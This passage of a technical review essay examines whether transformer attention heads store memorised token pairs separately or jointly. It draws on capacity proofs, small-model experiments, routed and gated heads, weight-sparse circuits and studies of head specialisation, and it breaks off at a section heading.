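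Dana and colleagues prove a bound for the one-layer model itself, with an input of any length. It can store at least

H d_h + d

associations, where d is the embedding dimension. In their model d_h also limits the value-output matrix, which squeezes each average into d_h numbers before expanding it again.

They begin by choosing the final vector for each input. Two dimensions are enough for any vocabulary, because if the unembedding vectors of the N tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, a final vector that points at one of them gives that token the largest logit. The rest is again a system of linear equations. For each input, the heads together produce H d_h numbers. The skip term adds another d, because an extra head that attends only to the last token can reproduce it. If these lists of H d_h + d numbers are linearly independent across the inputs, the equations can be solved for output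 matrices that send every input to its target.

Dana and colleagues show that the lists can be independent by considering one head's averages for all inputs together as its query-key matrix varies. If the averages always satisfied some fixed linear equation, a weighted sum of exponential functions would equal zero for every choice of the matrix. Such a sum of exponentials with different exponents cannot always be zero unless all the coefficients are zero. So there is always a choice of matrix that adds new dimensions, and they repeat the step for each head until they have enough.

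This proof does not assign any head its own inputs. Mahdavi and colleagues link each head to the examples that prompted its addition, but here every head acts on every input, and its attention pattern only has to differ enough from the others. The final equations again concern only the sum of the heads' outputs. A head could turn out to give the right answer alone on some inputs, but nothing in the argument makes that likely.

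The guarantee is also small. Dana and colleagues trained models with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, so that the table has 2,500 pairs, and an embedding dimension of 10. For 20 heads with a head dimension of 10, the bound is

20 × 10 + 10 = 210 pairs,

or 8.4% of the table. Guessing gets one in 50 of the remaining pairs right, which raises the guaranteed accuracy to 1/50 + (49/50)(210/2,500), or about 10.2%. Such a model has 9,020 parameters by their count, about 43 for every pair that the proof can place.

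### How much trained models store

Trained models do much better than the bound guarantees. With d and d_h both at 10, Dana and colleagues found that accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, as the bound predicts, but far more steeply. The gap was narrower in a very small model with ten tokens and an embedding dimension of 2, where each head added about 1.3 d_h stored pairs, compared with the d_h that the proof guarantees.

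Mahdavi and colleagues also found that accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of heads until the layer had memorised nearly everything (R² ≥ 0.98 for every dataset size). They trained layers with an embedding dimension of 64 on random queries, a shared context of 32 vectors and labels drawn at random from 100 classes. In a separate test, the largest dataset they found that a layer could memorise perfectly had about 550 examples with four heads and about 1,300 with eight. Their theorem guarantees at least 125 and 249 examples, respectively.

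Part of this gap arises because the two tasks differ. The theorem guarantees exact reproduction of any real numbers, whereas a classifier has much more freedom because it only has to give the right label the highest score.

The attention patterns in these two trained layers resembled those in the proof. Most heads were saturated for most examples, with more than 99% of their attention on one vector, and almost every example had at least one unsaturated head. But the example with labels 5, 2 and 9 shows that heads can follow this pattern and still give wrong answers on their own.

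The effect of the head dimension is less clear. When Dana and colleagues varied d_h with 20 heads and d = 10, the number of stored pairs grew with the square of d_h. Five-layer models behaved the same way. If this held generally, a few wide heads would store more per parameter than many narrow ones, since doubling d_h doubles a head's parameters but would quadruple its contribution. However, with 200 tokens and d = 50, the number of stored pairs grew only linearly with d_h, and Dana and colleagues suggest that difficulties in training the smaller models may have produced the quadratic curve.

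Results from Mahdavi and colleagues support that explanation. Their layers trained faster with larger head dimensions, so a head dimension above the context size seemed to help at first. After 300,000 training steps the advantage had disappeared, as their theorem predicts. Dana and colleagues trained for about 4,000 steps, so their curves may partly measure how quickly a model learns rather than how much it can hold.

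Dana and colleagues also compared attention-only models with models that include an MLP, at equal parameter counts. Only the attention-only models improved steadily with size, which they attribute to the MLP being harder to optimise. They expect MLPs to store more once training is no longer the limit.

Nichani and colleagues trained models that combine attention with an MLP on their own task, and counted a set of facts as stored if accuracy reached 99%. The number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters across many model shapes, including models with 4 or 16 heads. With 1,024 facts, they could shift parameters from the MLP to the attention layer and keep accuracy close to 100%, as long as the heads stayed large enough to pick out the subject and relation tokens.

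### Why linear growth fits both pictures

The number of pairs stored should grow linearly with the number of heads whether the heads store them separately or jointly, so the straight lines are not evidence for independent heads. If every head stores its own share of the table, twice as many heads should hold twice as many pairs. With joint storage, as in the proof by Dana and colleagues, each new head adds d_h columns to one large system of equations, which can then satisfy d_h more conditions.

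Separate and joint storage can reach almost the same total. Suppose that a fixed spare token precedes every pair, and that the embeddings are long enough to give each token its own direction, with separate directions for the outputs. Each head handles one possible second token, say L, and a group of d_h possible first tokens. If the pair ends in L and begins with a token from the group, the head attends to that first token, and its value-output matrix maps it to the right answer. Otherwise the head attends to the spare token, which the matrix maps to zero. The heads are then fully independent, and H of them store H d_h pairs, compared with the H d_h + d that the joint construction guarantees.

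Nichani and colleagues prove that any model that answers every question in their task correctly, whatever its architecture, needs a number of bits at least proportional to the number of facts. If each parameter holds a limited number of bits, capacity cannot grow faster than the parameter count, and every head adds the same number of parameters. Linear growth in capacity with the number of heads therefore shows that each new head is useful, but the heads may still store facts jointly.

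The lines count against all heads holding copies of the same answers. Extra heads would then add nothing, so models close to their capacity cannot consist mainly of copies. This argument barely applies to a model with spare capacity, and a table of 25 pairs may leave much of the capacity unused.

Comparing a layer's measured capacity with that of its own heads could still distinguish separate from joint storage. If heads store independently, adding more of them does not raise the limit on what each can store. It should lower that limit, if anything, because each head must stay neutral on more inputs. A layer of H heads that stores more than H times what one head can store must therefore store some of it jointly.

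The figures from Mahdavi and colleagues point slightly in this direction. Their four-head layer stored about 138 examples per head and their eight-head layer about 163. If each head could independently store 163 examples, four heads should have stored about 650, but they stored about 550. Both totals are approximate, though, and Mahdavi and colleagues warn that gradient descent does not always find the best weights, so the four-head layer may have stored somewhat less than it could.

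### The case for many small heads

None of these proofs explains why a model should have many heads. The bound by Dana and colleagues, for example, is the same for 20 heads of dimension 5 as for 10 heads of dimension 10. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) offers a reason based on interference, but its argument concerns where heads attend rather than what they output.

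In Adler's task, each of m items has one partner. Given a set of items, the layer has to find each item's partner if it is in the set. Each item needs to attend to at most one other, so the usual explanation for multiple heads, that they let a token attend to several others at once, does not apply. The limited resource is the total key dimension, the number of heads times the dimension d_k in which each head compares items.

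When there are more items than embedding dimensions, the embeddings overlap. A head that tries to recognise one item also picks up a little of every other item it handles. Adler gives each item a random code of length d_k, so that a true partner scores about d_k. If the head is responsible for B items, the noise from overlapping embeddings is roughly

(B/d) √(d_k log m)

where d is again the embedding dimension. For the signal to stay above the noise, d_k has to be at least a constant times (B/d)² log m.

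With 256 items and 32 embedding dimensions, a single head has B = 256 and B/d = 8, so it needs a key dimension of about 64 log m, leaving out the constant. If eight heads take 32 items each, B/d is 1 and each head needs only about log m. The total key dimension is then about 8 log m, an eighth of what the single head needs. Adler notes that this comparison applies to single heads built the same way and does not rule out a more efficient design for one head.

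Experiments agreed with the prediction. Adler trained layers with frozen random embeddings and looked for the smallest total key dimension at which a layer found partners almost perfectly. This minimum was close to 1.19 m log m / d across the sizes tested (R² = 0.944). The best number of heads rose roughly in proportion to m/d, and in the main experiments the best heads were narrow, with key dimensions between 5 and 24. With 256 items and 32 dimensions, a single head often failed at every total key dimension tried, while several small heads succeeded with a much smaller total. The advantage of using several heads persisted with softmax attention and in a full one-layer transformer with frozen GPT-2 token embeddings.

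Of all these constructions, Adler's comes closest to independent heads, since one head finds each item's partner without help. The main version of the model makes this easy by taking the *highest* score that any head gives to a possible partner, so a head with nothing to contribute does no harm as long as its scores stay low. A transformer instead adds its heads' outputs, so such a head must keep its output from affecting the sum. Adler also points out that bounds on how many partners a layer can find do not imply bounds on how many arbitrary next tokens it can memorise, or vice versa.

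This difference may explain why Adler's results favour narrow heads while the quadratic curve in Dana and colleagues' small models favours wide ones. Adler froze the embeddings, so any overlap between them remained and the heads had to work around it. Dana and colleagues trained the embeddings along with the heads, so training could arrange the embeddings to suit the table.

Adler also connects the theory to pruning. If a layer has more capacity than its task requires, many heads can be removed, and several heads may store the same important relation because repetition reduces noise.

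## The direct experiment: three heads and a table of 25 pairs

The capacity proofs show what weights could do, but not which arrangement gradient descent finds. Dana therefore trained a model and examined its internals. The model has three heads and a vocabulary of five tokens, so the table holds 25 pairs. The embedding and head dimensions are both 3, which makes the model small enough to draw.

### Drawing the model on a torus

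The drawings rely on layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then rescales the vector to a fixed length. With three coordinates, the subtraction leaves vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. These vectors form a plane, and rescaling puts them on a circle in that plane. Dana normalises the token embeddings directly, so every token is a point on this circle and a single angle describes it. A pair of tokens is then a pair of angles, and all pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring. The torus can be cut open and drawn as a square whose opposite sides represent the same points.

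The model can process any two angles, including angles that match no token. Dana could therefore colour every point of the square by the token the model predicts there, and mark the 25 real pairs as dots. The dots form a five-by-five grid, since a token has the same angle in both positions. The model has memorised a pair if its dot lies in a region of the right colour.

The coloured regions had intricate borders, which Dana attributes mainly to the attention patterns. With two tokens, a head's attention depends only on the difference between their scores. This difference is a sum of sines and cosines of the two angles, and the nine entries of the head's query-key matrix control it. The head splits its attention evenly along the line where the difference is zero. By changing the nine entries, Dana could bend this line into many different shapes.

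The model would be easier to describe if its attention were saturated, because each head would read only one token of the pair. The three heads could then read a pair in at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Within one combination, the model's logits are the sum of one list for the first token and another for the second. If this sum gives the wrong answer for a pair, the model can get that pair right only if at least one head switches to the other token.

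When Dana added the heads' outputs, the dividing lines of all three were visible in the total. But after the unembedding turned the total into predictions, the borders between predicted tokens no longer matched the heads' lines in any obvious way. This is weak evidence about storage, because the table tests the model at only 25 points and training does not constrain the borders between those points.

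### One head at a time

For a more direct test, Dana removed two of the three heads at a time and mapped the remaining head's predictions. If the heads had divided the table, each should have been right on different pairs, and Dana expected the three solo accuracies to add up to 1. The maps showed that the heads did not cover different pairs. This matters more than the total, which means little without the correction for guessing.

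Dana suspects that the test is unfair, because no head was trained to predict alone and removing heads may put the model in a state it never met in training. The unfamiliar state would be a serious problem in a deep network, but not in a one-layer model, where each head contributes the same logits whether or not the other heads are there. The lack of training to predict alone doesn't make the test unfair either, because under the independent-heads picture the heads should end up able to do so anyway.

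The objection is stronger if the heads hold separate shares but also add constant preferences that cancel in the sum. Mean ablation would have kept those constants balanced, but Dana removed the heads completely. The solo maps are therefore evidence against clean separation in this model, although such constants could still hide some separation.

### Mixing the heads

Dana also tried a gentler test, which multiplies the three heads' outputs by non-negative weights c₀, c₁ and c₂ that add up to 1. Each mixture corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners represent one head alone, the sides represent mixtures of two heads, and the centre represents a weight of one third for each head.

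Such a triangle can distinguish the ways of storing a table. The example with three heads, six inputs and no skip term gives these predictions:

| Arrangement | Mixtures that get all six inputs right | Share of the triangle's area |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | all three weights above zero | 100% |
| Copies | every mixture | 100% |
| Joint with slack | every weight below 2/3 | 67% |
| Joint without slack | every weight below 2/5 | 4% |

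With separate shares, only one head scores any answer above the others on a given input, and reducing that head's weight does not change which answer wins. Accuracy is therefore perfect up to the edges of the triangle, where one head's weight reaches zero. With copies, accuracy is perfect even at the corners. In the joint models, the right answer always gets a total score of 2, while each wrong answer gets 3 or 5 times the weight of the head that adds to its score, so a wrong answer wins if its head's weight is too large.

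In the trained model, accuracy on the whole table was highest at the centre. Joint storage predicts a peak there, but separate heads that were only roughly neutral outside their shares could also produce one. The skip term also makes it hard to compare the centre with training. Every head has a weight of 1 in training but one third at the centre, which Dana describes as the point that corresponds to training. The formula for the plots contains only the three heads. If the plots leave the skip term out, they lack part of the sum that the heads learned to complement. If they include it at full strength, it is three times as strong relative to the heads as in training.

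This could make separate storage look joint. Suppose each head adds 5 to the right answer on its own share, and the skip term favours a wrong answer by 1 on at least one input in every share. A mixture then gets the whole table right only if every weight exceeds 0.2, which is true in 16% of the triangle, a region around the centre. If the skip term favours the wrong answers by 2, no mixture gets everything right, although the intact model does. If the weights added up to 3 instead, the centre would be the trained model itself, so at least one mixture would get everything right.

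Dana drew a separate triangle for each answer token, using the roughly five input pairs with that answer. The patterns varied with the random seed. Sometimes accuracy was highest in one corner, which Dana takes to mean that one head was mostly responsible for those pairs. In other runs, accuracy was high in two corners, high along the side between two corners, or followed no recognisable pattern.

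High accuracy in one corner can come from a head that favours token M on every input, which gets all the M pairs right without having stored any of them. To rule this out, one would have to check how often the same head answers M to the other 20 or so pairs. When accuracy is high in two corners, Dana concludes that the third head is useless, but it may be useless for that answer and still be needed for others. The two good heads look like copies of each other on those pairs. High accuracy only between two corners is the clearest sign of joint storage, since neither head gets the pairs right alone but a blend of the two does.

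So different runs seem to store the same kind of table in different ways, and Dana does not claim that the triangles reveal a common mechanism. Each answer has only about five pairs, so a single pair changes its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, which also makes it hard to tell a pattern from luck.

### Training one head after another

In the remaining test, Dana checked whether the heads could do well by specialising in different pairs. Dana trained one head alone, froze it, trained the next head alongside it, and continued in this way. The method resembles boosting, a machine learning technique in which each new model corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Dana reasoned that if a good solution with specialised heads existed, this procedure might find it.

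The boosted model did worse than a model with the same number of heads trained together. Dana concluded that dividing the memorisation among the heads is not optimal and that training will therefore not produce it. In Dana's words, modularity of the heads is not an "implicit bias" of stochastic gradient descent, meaning a kind of solution that the method tends to find without an explicit requirement.

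The later heads got less training time than the first. Dana shortened their training to keep the total time reasonable, after seeing that the boosted model was less capable anyway. Some of the final gap may be due to unfinished training.

Even with equal training time, training heads in sequence can miss a good division of the inputs. Suppose there are six inputs and a head can hold only one of three sets: inputs 1 to 3, inputs 4 to 6, or inputs 2 to 5. The first head stores the most by holding inputs 2 to 5. The second can then add only input 1 or input 6, so the model holds five inputs. Two heads holding 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 would cover all six, but the first head would have to hold fewer inputs than it could. A failure of boosting therefore shows only that one greedy way of dividing the table reduces how much the heads store.

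Boosting does not really train heads to store separate shares either. The first head's training error covers all 25 pairs, so training pushes it to fit every pair and does not teach it to stay neutral on those it can't store. The next head then has to correct the first head's errors. Suppose the right answer is M, and the frozen head gives K a logit of 3 and M a logit of 2. The new head can fix this by subtracting 2 from K. The sum now gives M, but the new head adds nothing to M's logit, and the frozen head alone still gives K. A boosted model could reach 100% accuracy this way with thoroughly joint storage.

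The embeddings are another complication. If they are frozen together with the first head, every later head has to use angles that suited the first head alone. If they remain trainable, later training changes the first head's output even though its own matrices stay fixed.

Training can find a solution that uses capacity inefficiently. When a model has more capacity than it needs, many different sets of weights give a training error close to zero, and capacity does not determine which of them training finds. Dana acknowledges part of this, writing that a boosted model that can't remember as much as a normal one has too few parameters.

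### Would more heads be enough?

Dana argues that with enough heads (about N²/d), each head could remember a different set of pairs, but that this specialisation still does not emerge by default. For five tokens and three dimensions, N²/d is about 8.3, so the model would need nine heads. The model in this experiment has three, so we can't infer from it what nine heads would do.

The number comes from the capacity bound that Dana and colleagues proved for this architecture. For three heads, the bound guarantees only 3 × 3 + 3 = 12 of the 25 pairs, or 58.4% accuracy with guessing included. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the jointly trained model can hold the whole table, let alone a model with separate shares.

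With nine heads, the bound covers all 25 pairs, but it guarantees only that the heads' outputs sum to the correct answer, not that each head answers its own pairs alone. The construction with fully independent heads reaches about the same capacity, but it needs a spare token and a separate direction for each token. Dana's model has neither, since its five tokens lie on one circle. The claim could still be true for this model, but it needs a different proof.

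Together, the solo maps are the best evidence in the post, because they measure almost exactly what the independent-heads picture predicts. The boosting result adds little to them. Separate heads plausibly don't emerge in this model by default, but the tests do not establish that separation would greatly reduce how much the model can memorise.

### Switching heads on and off

Dana ends by suggesting that anyone who wants heads with separate, readable memories should change the training to favour them, for example with a penalty. The post does not specify one, but one could measure how far each head's logits are from flat for each pair of tokens, multiply these numbers for every two heads, and add the products to the training error. This penalty is zero only when each token pair has at most one head with non-flat logits.

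Researchers who wanted better or faster models have also tried to divide work between heads by adding a gate, a number that depends on the input and multiplies a head's output. When the gate is zero, the head contributes nothing, whatever it attends to. Gates therefore remove the main obstacle to independent heads, which is that a softmax head cannot easily stay neutral.

Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads*, started from the same observation as Dana, that many heads can go without much loss. Instead of removing heads permanently, they wanted the model to use different heads for different inputs. They noticed that an ordinary attention layer is already an average over groups that each lack one head. With three heads,

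H₁ + H₂ + H₃ = ½ [ (H₂ + H₃) + (H₁ + H₃) + (H₁ + H₂) ]

where H₁ is the output of head 1, and so on. They treat each group as an expert and replace the equal weights with weights from a small network that reads the input.

Their experts are far from independent heads. With eight heads, each expert contains seven, and any two experts share six. Expert j leaves out head j, so if its gate weight is g_j, head j is multiplied by (8/7)(1 − g_j). Even giving all the weight to one expert removes only one head and multiplies the other seven by 8/7.

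Ordinary training, which updates the gates and the heads together, did not produce even this mild specialisation. The gates weighted all experts almost equally. Peng and colleagues suggest that joint training also lets experts compensate for each other's errors on the training data, which harms performance on new data. They therefore alternated between two steps. One updates the gates while the heads stay fixed. The other samples one expert, using the gate's weights as probabilities, and trains it to do the job without its missing head. This took about 1.2 times as long as ordinary training, and the gates made up 3–5% of the parameters.

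The table compares results on two translation tasks and one language modelling task. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human translations, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Model | English to German (BLEU, higher is better) | German to English (BLEU, higher is better) | Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heads | 27.6 | 34.6 | 19.03 |
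| Gates trained together with the heads | 27.5 | 34.8 | 19.12 |
| Random experts without gates | 27.7 | 34.9 | 19.26 |
| Gates trained in alternation | 28.4 | 35.5 | 18.71 |

Gates helped consistently only with the alternating training. To check whether the experts had specialised, Peng and colleagues used only the expert with the largest gate weight in each encoder layer of the English–German model. This lowered BLEU by 0.3, compared with 0.7 when the gates and heads had been trained together. In the model without gates, using random experts lowered BLEU by 0.8.

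The experts did specialise, but only slightly. The entropy of the gate weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, averaged 1.91, equivalent to an even spread over about 6.8 of the eight experts. Completely equal weights would give 2.08. Most experts had no recognisable subject. In the first layer, one responded mainly to computing terms, while the words linked to the others looked arbitrary. Smaller experts, which would be closer to single heads, did somewhat worse. With six heads per expert, the English–German score fell from 28.4 to 28.1, and Peng and colleagues report disappointing preliminary results for experts with even fewer heads.

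### From groups to single heads

Later designs choose individual heads. *Mixture of Attention Heads* (2022) uses a routing network that scores the heads for each token, keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. *MoH* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar router to the heads of a standard transformer, but keeps some heads active for every token. It also adds a term to the training error that discourages the router from sending most tokens to the same few heads.

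Their language models scored about as well or better with fewer heads active for each token. The smaller one averaged 43.9% on six benchmarks with ordinary attention and 45.4% with half of its heads active. Jin and colleagues think using fewer heads may have protected this small model from overfitting. A larger model, trained on 200 billion tokens, scored 47.9% with ordinary attention, 48.5% with three quarters of its heads active and 47.5% with half. Halving the active heads also shortened the attention computation for 512 tokens from 1.38 to 0.86 milliseconds, with the same kind of sparse matrix multiplication in both versions.

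They also converted an existing model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. With 75% of its heads active, the converted model beat the original by an average of 2.4 percentage points over 14 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for routing, because the converted model had also trained on another 400 billion tokens. The new training data could explain much of its largest gain, from 50.7% to 64.4% on CMMLU, a Chinese test of general knowledge.

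One of their results suggests that complete separation lowers accuracy. In an image classifier that used 75% of its heads, accuracy was 75.6% when the router chose all the active heads and 78.3% when some heads were always active. Jin and colleagues explain that the permanent heads hold knowledge that every input needs, such as grammar in a language model, so the others do not have to duplicate it. A random table contains no such common knowledge, so separation could lower accuracy less there. Inactive heads also hurt image generation more than classification. The generators did slightly better than ordinary ones with 90% of their heads active, but worse with 75%.

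*Grouped Query Experts* (2026) describes a router that selects heads within fixed groups, so that every group contributes something for every token. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) reports a model in which a quarter of the heads are active for each token. Across four datasets, most heads were active for roughly a quarter of the tokens, though individual heads were clearly active more often on some tasks than on others. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such routers with gates that continuously scale each head's output, and so can suppress a head for a particular token without a strict choice between heads.

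These models show that different inputs can use different heads with little loss in performance, and sometimes a gain, but not that a head can produce the right answer alone. If eight of 16 heads are active for a token, the right answer may appear only in the sum of those eight heads' outputs. Jin and colleagues found that the use of heads differed between tasks, but a head can be active in a task without storing a complete answer to it.

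Applying gates to Dana's table would add a further complication, because a gate can memorise too. With five heads, each head could always output a different one of the five tokens, while a gate activates exactly one head for each pair. If the gate always chooses correctly, accuracy is 100%, each head is right on its own set of pairs, and the solo accuracies add up to exactly 1. However, the whole table is stored in the gate and none of it in the heads. Even with three heads, a free choice of head for each pair carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, compared with the log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits needed to specify the answer.

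The router that Jin and colleagues use would limit this problem, because it reads only the current token. In a one-layer model, the vector at the second position contains nothing about the first token, so all pairs with the same second token would go to the same head or heads. The router could divide the table only by columns, and the heads would have to store the contents of each column. With one active head per pair, such a model would show fairly directly how much memory capacity is lost through separation.

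### Removing most of the weights

In November 2025, OpenAI published a different way to make a network's parts easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of such a network can read from and write to only a few others, so the network is less likely to spread one concept across many parts.

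They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when all nodes outside it, such as neurons or single channels of a head, were fixed at their average values. The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the rest of the network did not hold a complete copy of the circuit.

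In some of these circuits, a single head has a clear role. In the circuit that closes strings, an early MLP layer marks the position and type of a quotation mark, and one head in a later layer finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This circuit needs only nine connections. Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two, using a head that writes its signal only inside nested lists. On flat lists, most of this head's attention goes to an attention sink, a place where attention has no effect on the output. Gao and colleagues used their description of this circuit to make the model wrongly close a flat list with two brackets, by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

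Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, zeroing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. In harder tasks, several nodes often still share a concept.

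Quotation marks and brackets follow rules, and a rule can fit into nine connections. A random table of 25 pairs contains about 58 bits that no rule can compress, so its circuit could not shrink in the same way. Sparsity also acts on single weights, regardless of which head they belong to. It would therefore still allow two heads with very few non-zero weights to each supply half of an answer, which the penalty on the product of the heads' preferences would discourage.

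## When training makes heads specialise in small models

Ordinary training sometimes divides work between heads without added gates, routers or sparse weights. This happens in some small models whose tasks have parts, such as several regression problems or a list of numbers to sort. Dana's three heads did not divide the random table between them, and the conditions under which heads do specialise give some idea of what such a table lacks.

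### How a small lead grows

The clearest case comes from a proof in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024), which studies one layer of softmax heads that has to solve several regression problems at once. Each input contains a series of worked examples, each pairing a list of numbers with a list of answers, followed by a new list of numbers for which the model has to give the answers. The numbers might come in groups of three, for instance, with the first group determining the first answer and the second group the second. The model has to infer the formulas from the examples (in-context learning) because they change with every input and so can't be stored in its weights.

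A head can solve one of these tasks by attending more to examples that resemble the new list and averaging their answers. Two quantities describe what head h does for a given task. Its attention strength α_h is how much similarity in that task's numbers affects its attention, and its output strength μ_h is how much of the averaged answer it adds to the model's output. For any two heads, Chen and colleagues show that early training approximately follows

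d/dt log(α₁/α₂) = c (μ₁ − μ₂)

d/dt log(μ₁/μ₂) = k (α₁ − α₂)

where c and k are positive constants. All heads start with the same attention strength. If head 1 starts with a slightly larger output strength, its attention strength grows faster than head 2's, by the first equation. By the second, this increases its lead in output strength, which speeds up its attention strength further. The heads also interfere with each other, because training reduces the error of their sum, but early on the interference is almost the same for every head and cancels in the comparison.

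The error therefore falls slowly while the leads build up, drops suddenly as one head takes over each task, and then levels off. By the end, the other heads' output strengths for that task are exponentially small, and the head that took over behaves like the best possible single head trained on that task alone.

The theorem requires at least as many heads as tasks, very small starting weights and, for each task, one head with a clear initial lead. It also assumes unlimited training data and starting weights that already separate the tasks into different directions. So it explains how each task becomes assigned to a head during training, but not how the model learns to separate the tasks. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption about separate directions by showing that weights of this form come close to the lowest error a single head can reach.

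Dividing the tasks among heads also reduces error. If there are H equally hard tasks and one head for each, the best single head has roughly H times the error of the trained model. A single head has to use the same attention weights for every task. The more numbers it compares, the more its attention concentrates on a few examples, and the less noise it averages out.

These heads are separate in a different way from the ones Dana looked for. Every input includes all the tasks, so each head that specialised in a task contributes its part of the answer on every input. Dana's independent heads would each handle different inputs. The regression heads can also stay neutral far more easily, because each task has its own place in the output. A head can leave the other tasks alone by always writing zero in their places, whatever it attends to. If there are more heads than tasks, the surplus heads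 contribute almost nothing, so pruning them would have almost no effect.

### Heads that write to the same place

Separation is harder when all the heads share one output. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study inputs in which every token is a vector of random noise and one token also contains a signal. The signal is a different combination of the same few directions in each input. The model has to output the token that contains the signal. Each head has one trainable vector, attends to tokens that resemble that vector and outputs their weighted average. The model's output is the unweighted average of the heads' outputs, so it can only succeed by attending to the right token.

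The heads do not specialise at first. If the signal has a nonzero average, they all move towards that average together. Heads with the same vector receive the same updates, so only small random differences between heads can separate them. These differences grow exponentially but start very small. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions and two heads, the heads began to learn the average direction after about one unit of training time and to separate after about ten.

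The heads separate along one direction at a time, starting with the direction in which the signal varies most. With four heads and two directions, the heads first split into two pairs along the stronger direction, and each pair then splits along the weaker one. Each head ends up with a different combination of plus and minus signs along the two directions. The heads learn the directions one after another, but none specialises in a single direction. Sagitova and colleagues point out that this differs from the regression model, in which each head takes over one task.

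The heads also interfere with each other, because a softmax head must always attend to something. Suppose one head recognises a signal and another recognises its exact opposite. When the signal appears, the second head adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax heads cannot reduce the error to zero if the signal can appear with either sign. Giving each head a fixed weight does not help, because the head that adds noise changes from input to input.

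They therefore compared softmax with two alternatives on the same data. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head's attention can sum to less than one. With a strong enough signal, softmax-1 can bring the error close to zero. Bayes-softmax normalises the scores of all heads together, so a head with low scores contributes little. Bayes-softmax heads did tend to learn single directions. When ten heads had to find an image of a handwritten digit among patches of noise, each softmax head again learned a mixture of digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned clearly distinct ones.

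This comparison is direct evidence that the difficulty of staying neutral hinders separation. But the effect may be weaker in a memorisation task. Sagitova and colleagues measure squared error, which increases with any noise, whereas a model that memorises next tokens only has to give the correct token the highest logit.

They also pruned trained models with eight heads and four signal directions. They could remove about four heads without serious loss, which left roughly one head per direction. When they pruned further, the models with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax, whose heads were more specialised, deteriorated more than the ordinary softmax model. This is the opposite of what Dana's argument from pruning would suggest.

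### Splitting a range of numbers

In both of these models the researchers built the parts into the task, but heads can also divide a task that has no built-in parts, such as sorting. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer attention-only transformers to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The input contains the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted list so far, and the model predicts the next number. The standard model had two heads of dimension 48 and a residual stream of dimension 96.

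To sort, a head has to attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copy it to the output. The models learned to do this in roughly the first hundred training steps. For a while after that, the two heads copied partly overlapping sets of numbers. Later the overlap disappeared, and each head copied only the numbers in its own ranges. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting and identify it from the heads' weights, which show which numbers each head copies.

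This split comes close to the independent-heads picture. If the next number lies in head 1's range, head 1 can supply it, and head 2 can stay nearly neutral by attending to a number that it does not copy. The split therefore provides the harmless tokens that a softmax head needs. Nichani and colleagues used a similar assignment of tokens to heads in their proof, but here training produced it.

Urdshals and Urdshals explain the ranges by the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. If the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, the head has to attend to 12 much more than to 15, so its attention scores have to fall steeply between them. Smaller gaps require a steeper slope, which is easier to fit into a narrow range. When they varied the average gap by more than a factor of ten, the product of gap and slope stayed nearly constant, and the ranges widened as the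 gaps grew.

The variation in the gaps also mattered. For datasets with similar average gaps, it determined which of three arrangements the two heads reached:

| Variation in the gaps | What the two heads do |
|---|---|
| Small | One head sorts, and the other has weights orders of magnitude smaller |
| Medium | One head copies all numbers, and the other works against the copying |
| Large | Each head copies its own ranges of numbers |

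Urdshals and Urdshals call the middle arrangement copy-suppression. The suppressing head slightly improves the predictions, even though the heads appear to disagree. Replacing its output with its average left the accuracy unchanged, but slightly raised the training error and made the model less confident. This head would therefore look useless in a pruning test that measured only accuracy.

One model passed through two of these arrangements during training. Its training lists had an average gap of about 2.2 with little variation, compared with 4.7 for the standard lists. The heads first split the numbers between them, but head 1's ranges shrank until head 2 copied everything and head 1 switched to suppression. Urdshals and Urdshals think the model benefited too little from a second head on such regular lists, so weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, could push head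 1's weights down. They also turned a split model into a copy-suppression model by training it further on these lists, but training a copy-suppression model on the standard lists did not turn it back.

The heads still divided the numbers without weight decay, though less cleanly. Adding heads did not make the division finer. In models with three or four heads, two split the numbers between them and the others copied or suppressed the whole range.

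Urdshals and Urdshals tested whether the split makes the model simpler by estimating its local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely training had to set the weights. It is defined using the set of nearby weights whose error is within some tolerance of the trained model's. Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume of this set by a factor of about 2^λ, so a lower λ means a simpler solution. The coefficient always fell when the heads split the numbers, even without weight decay. Urdshals and Urdshals take this as a sign that networks prefer simpler solutions. But the coefficient also fell slightly in a model with only one head, where no split is possible, so the split may not account for the whole drop.

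### Several heads for one rule

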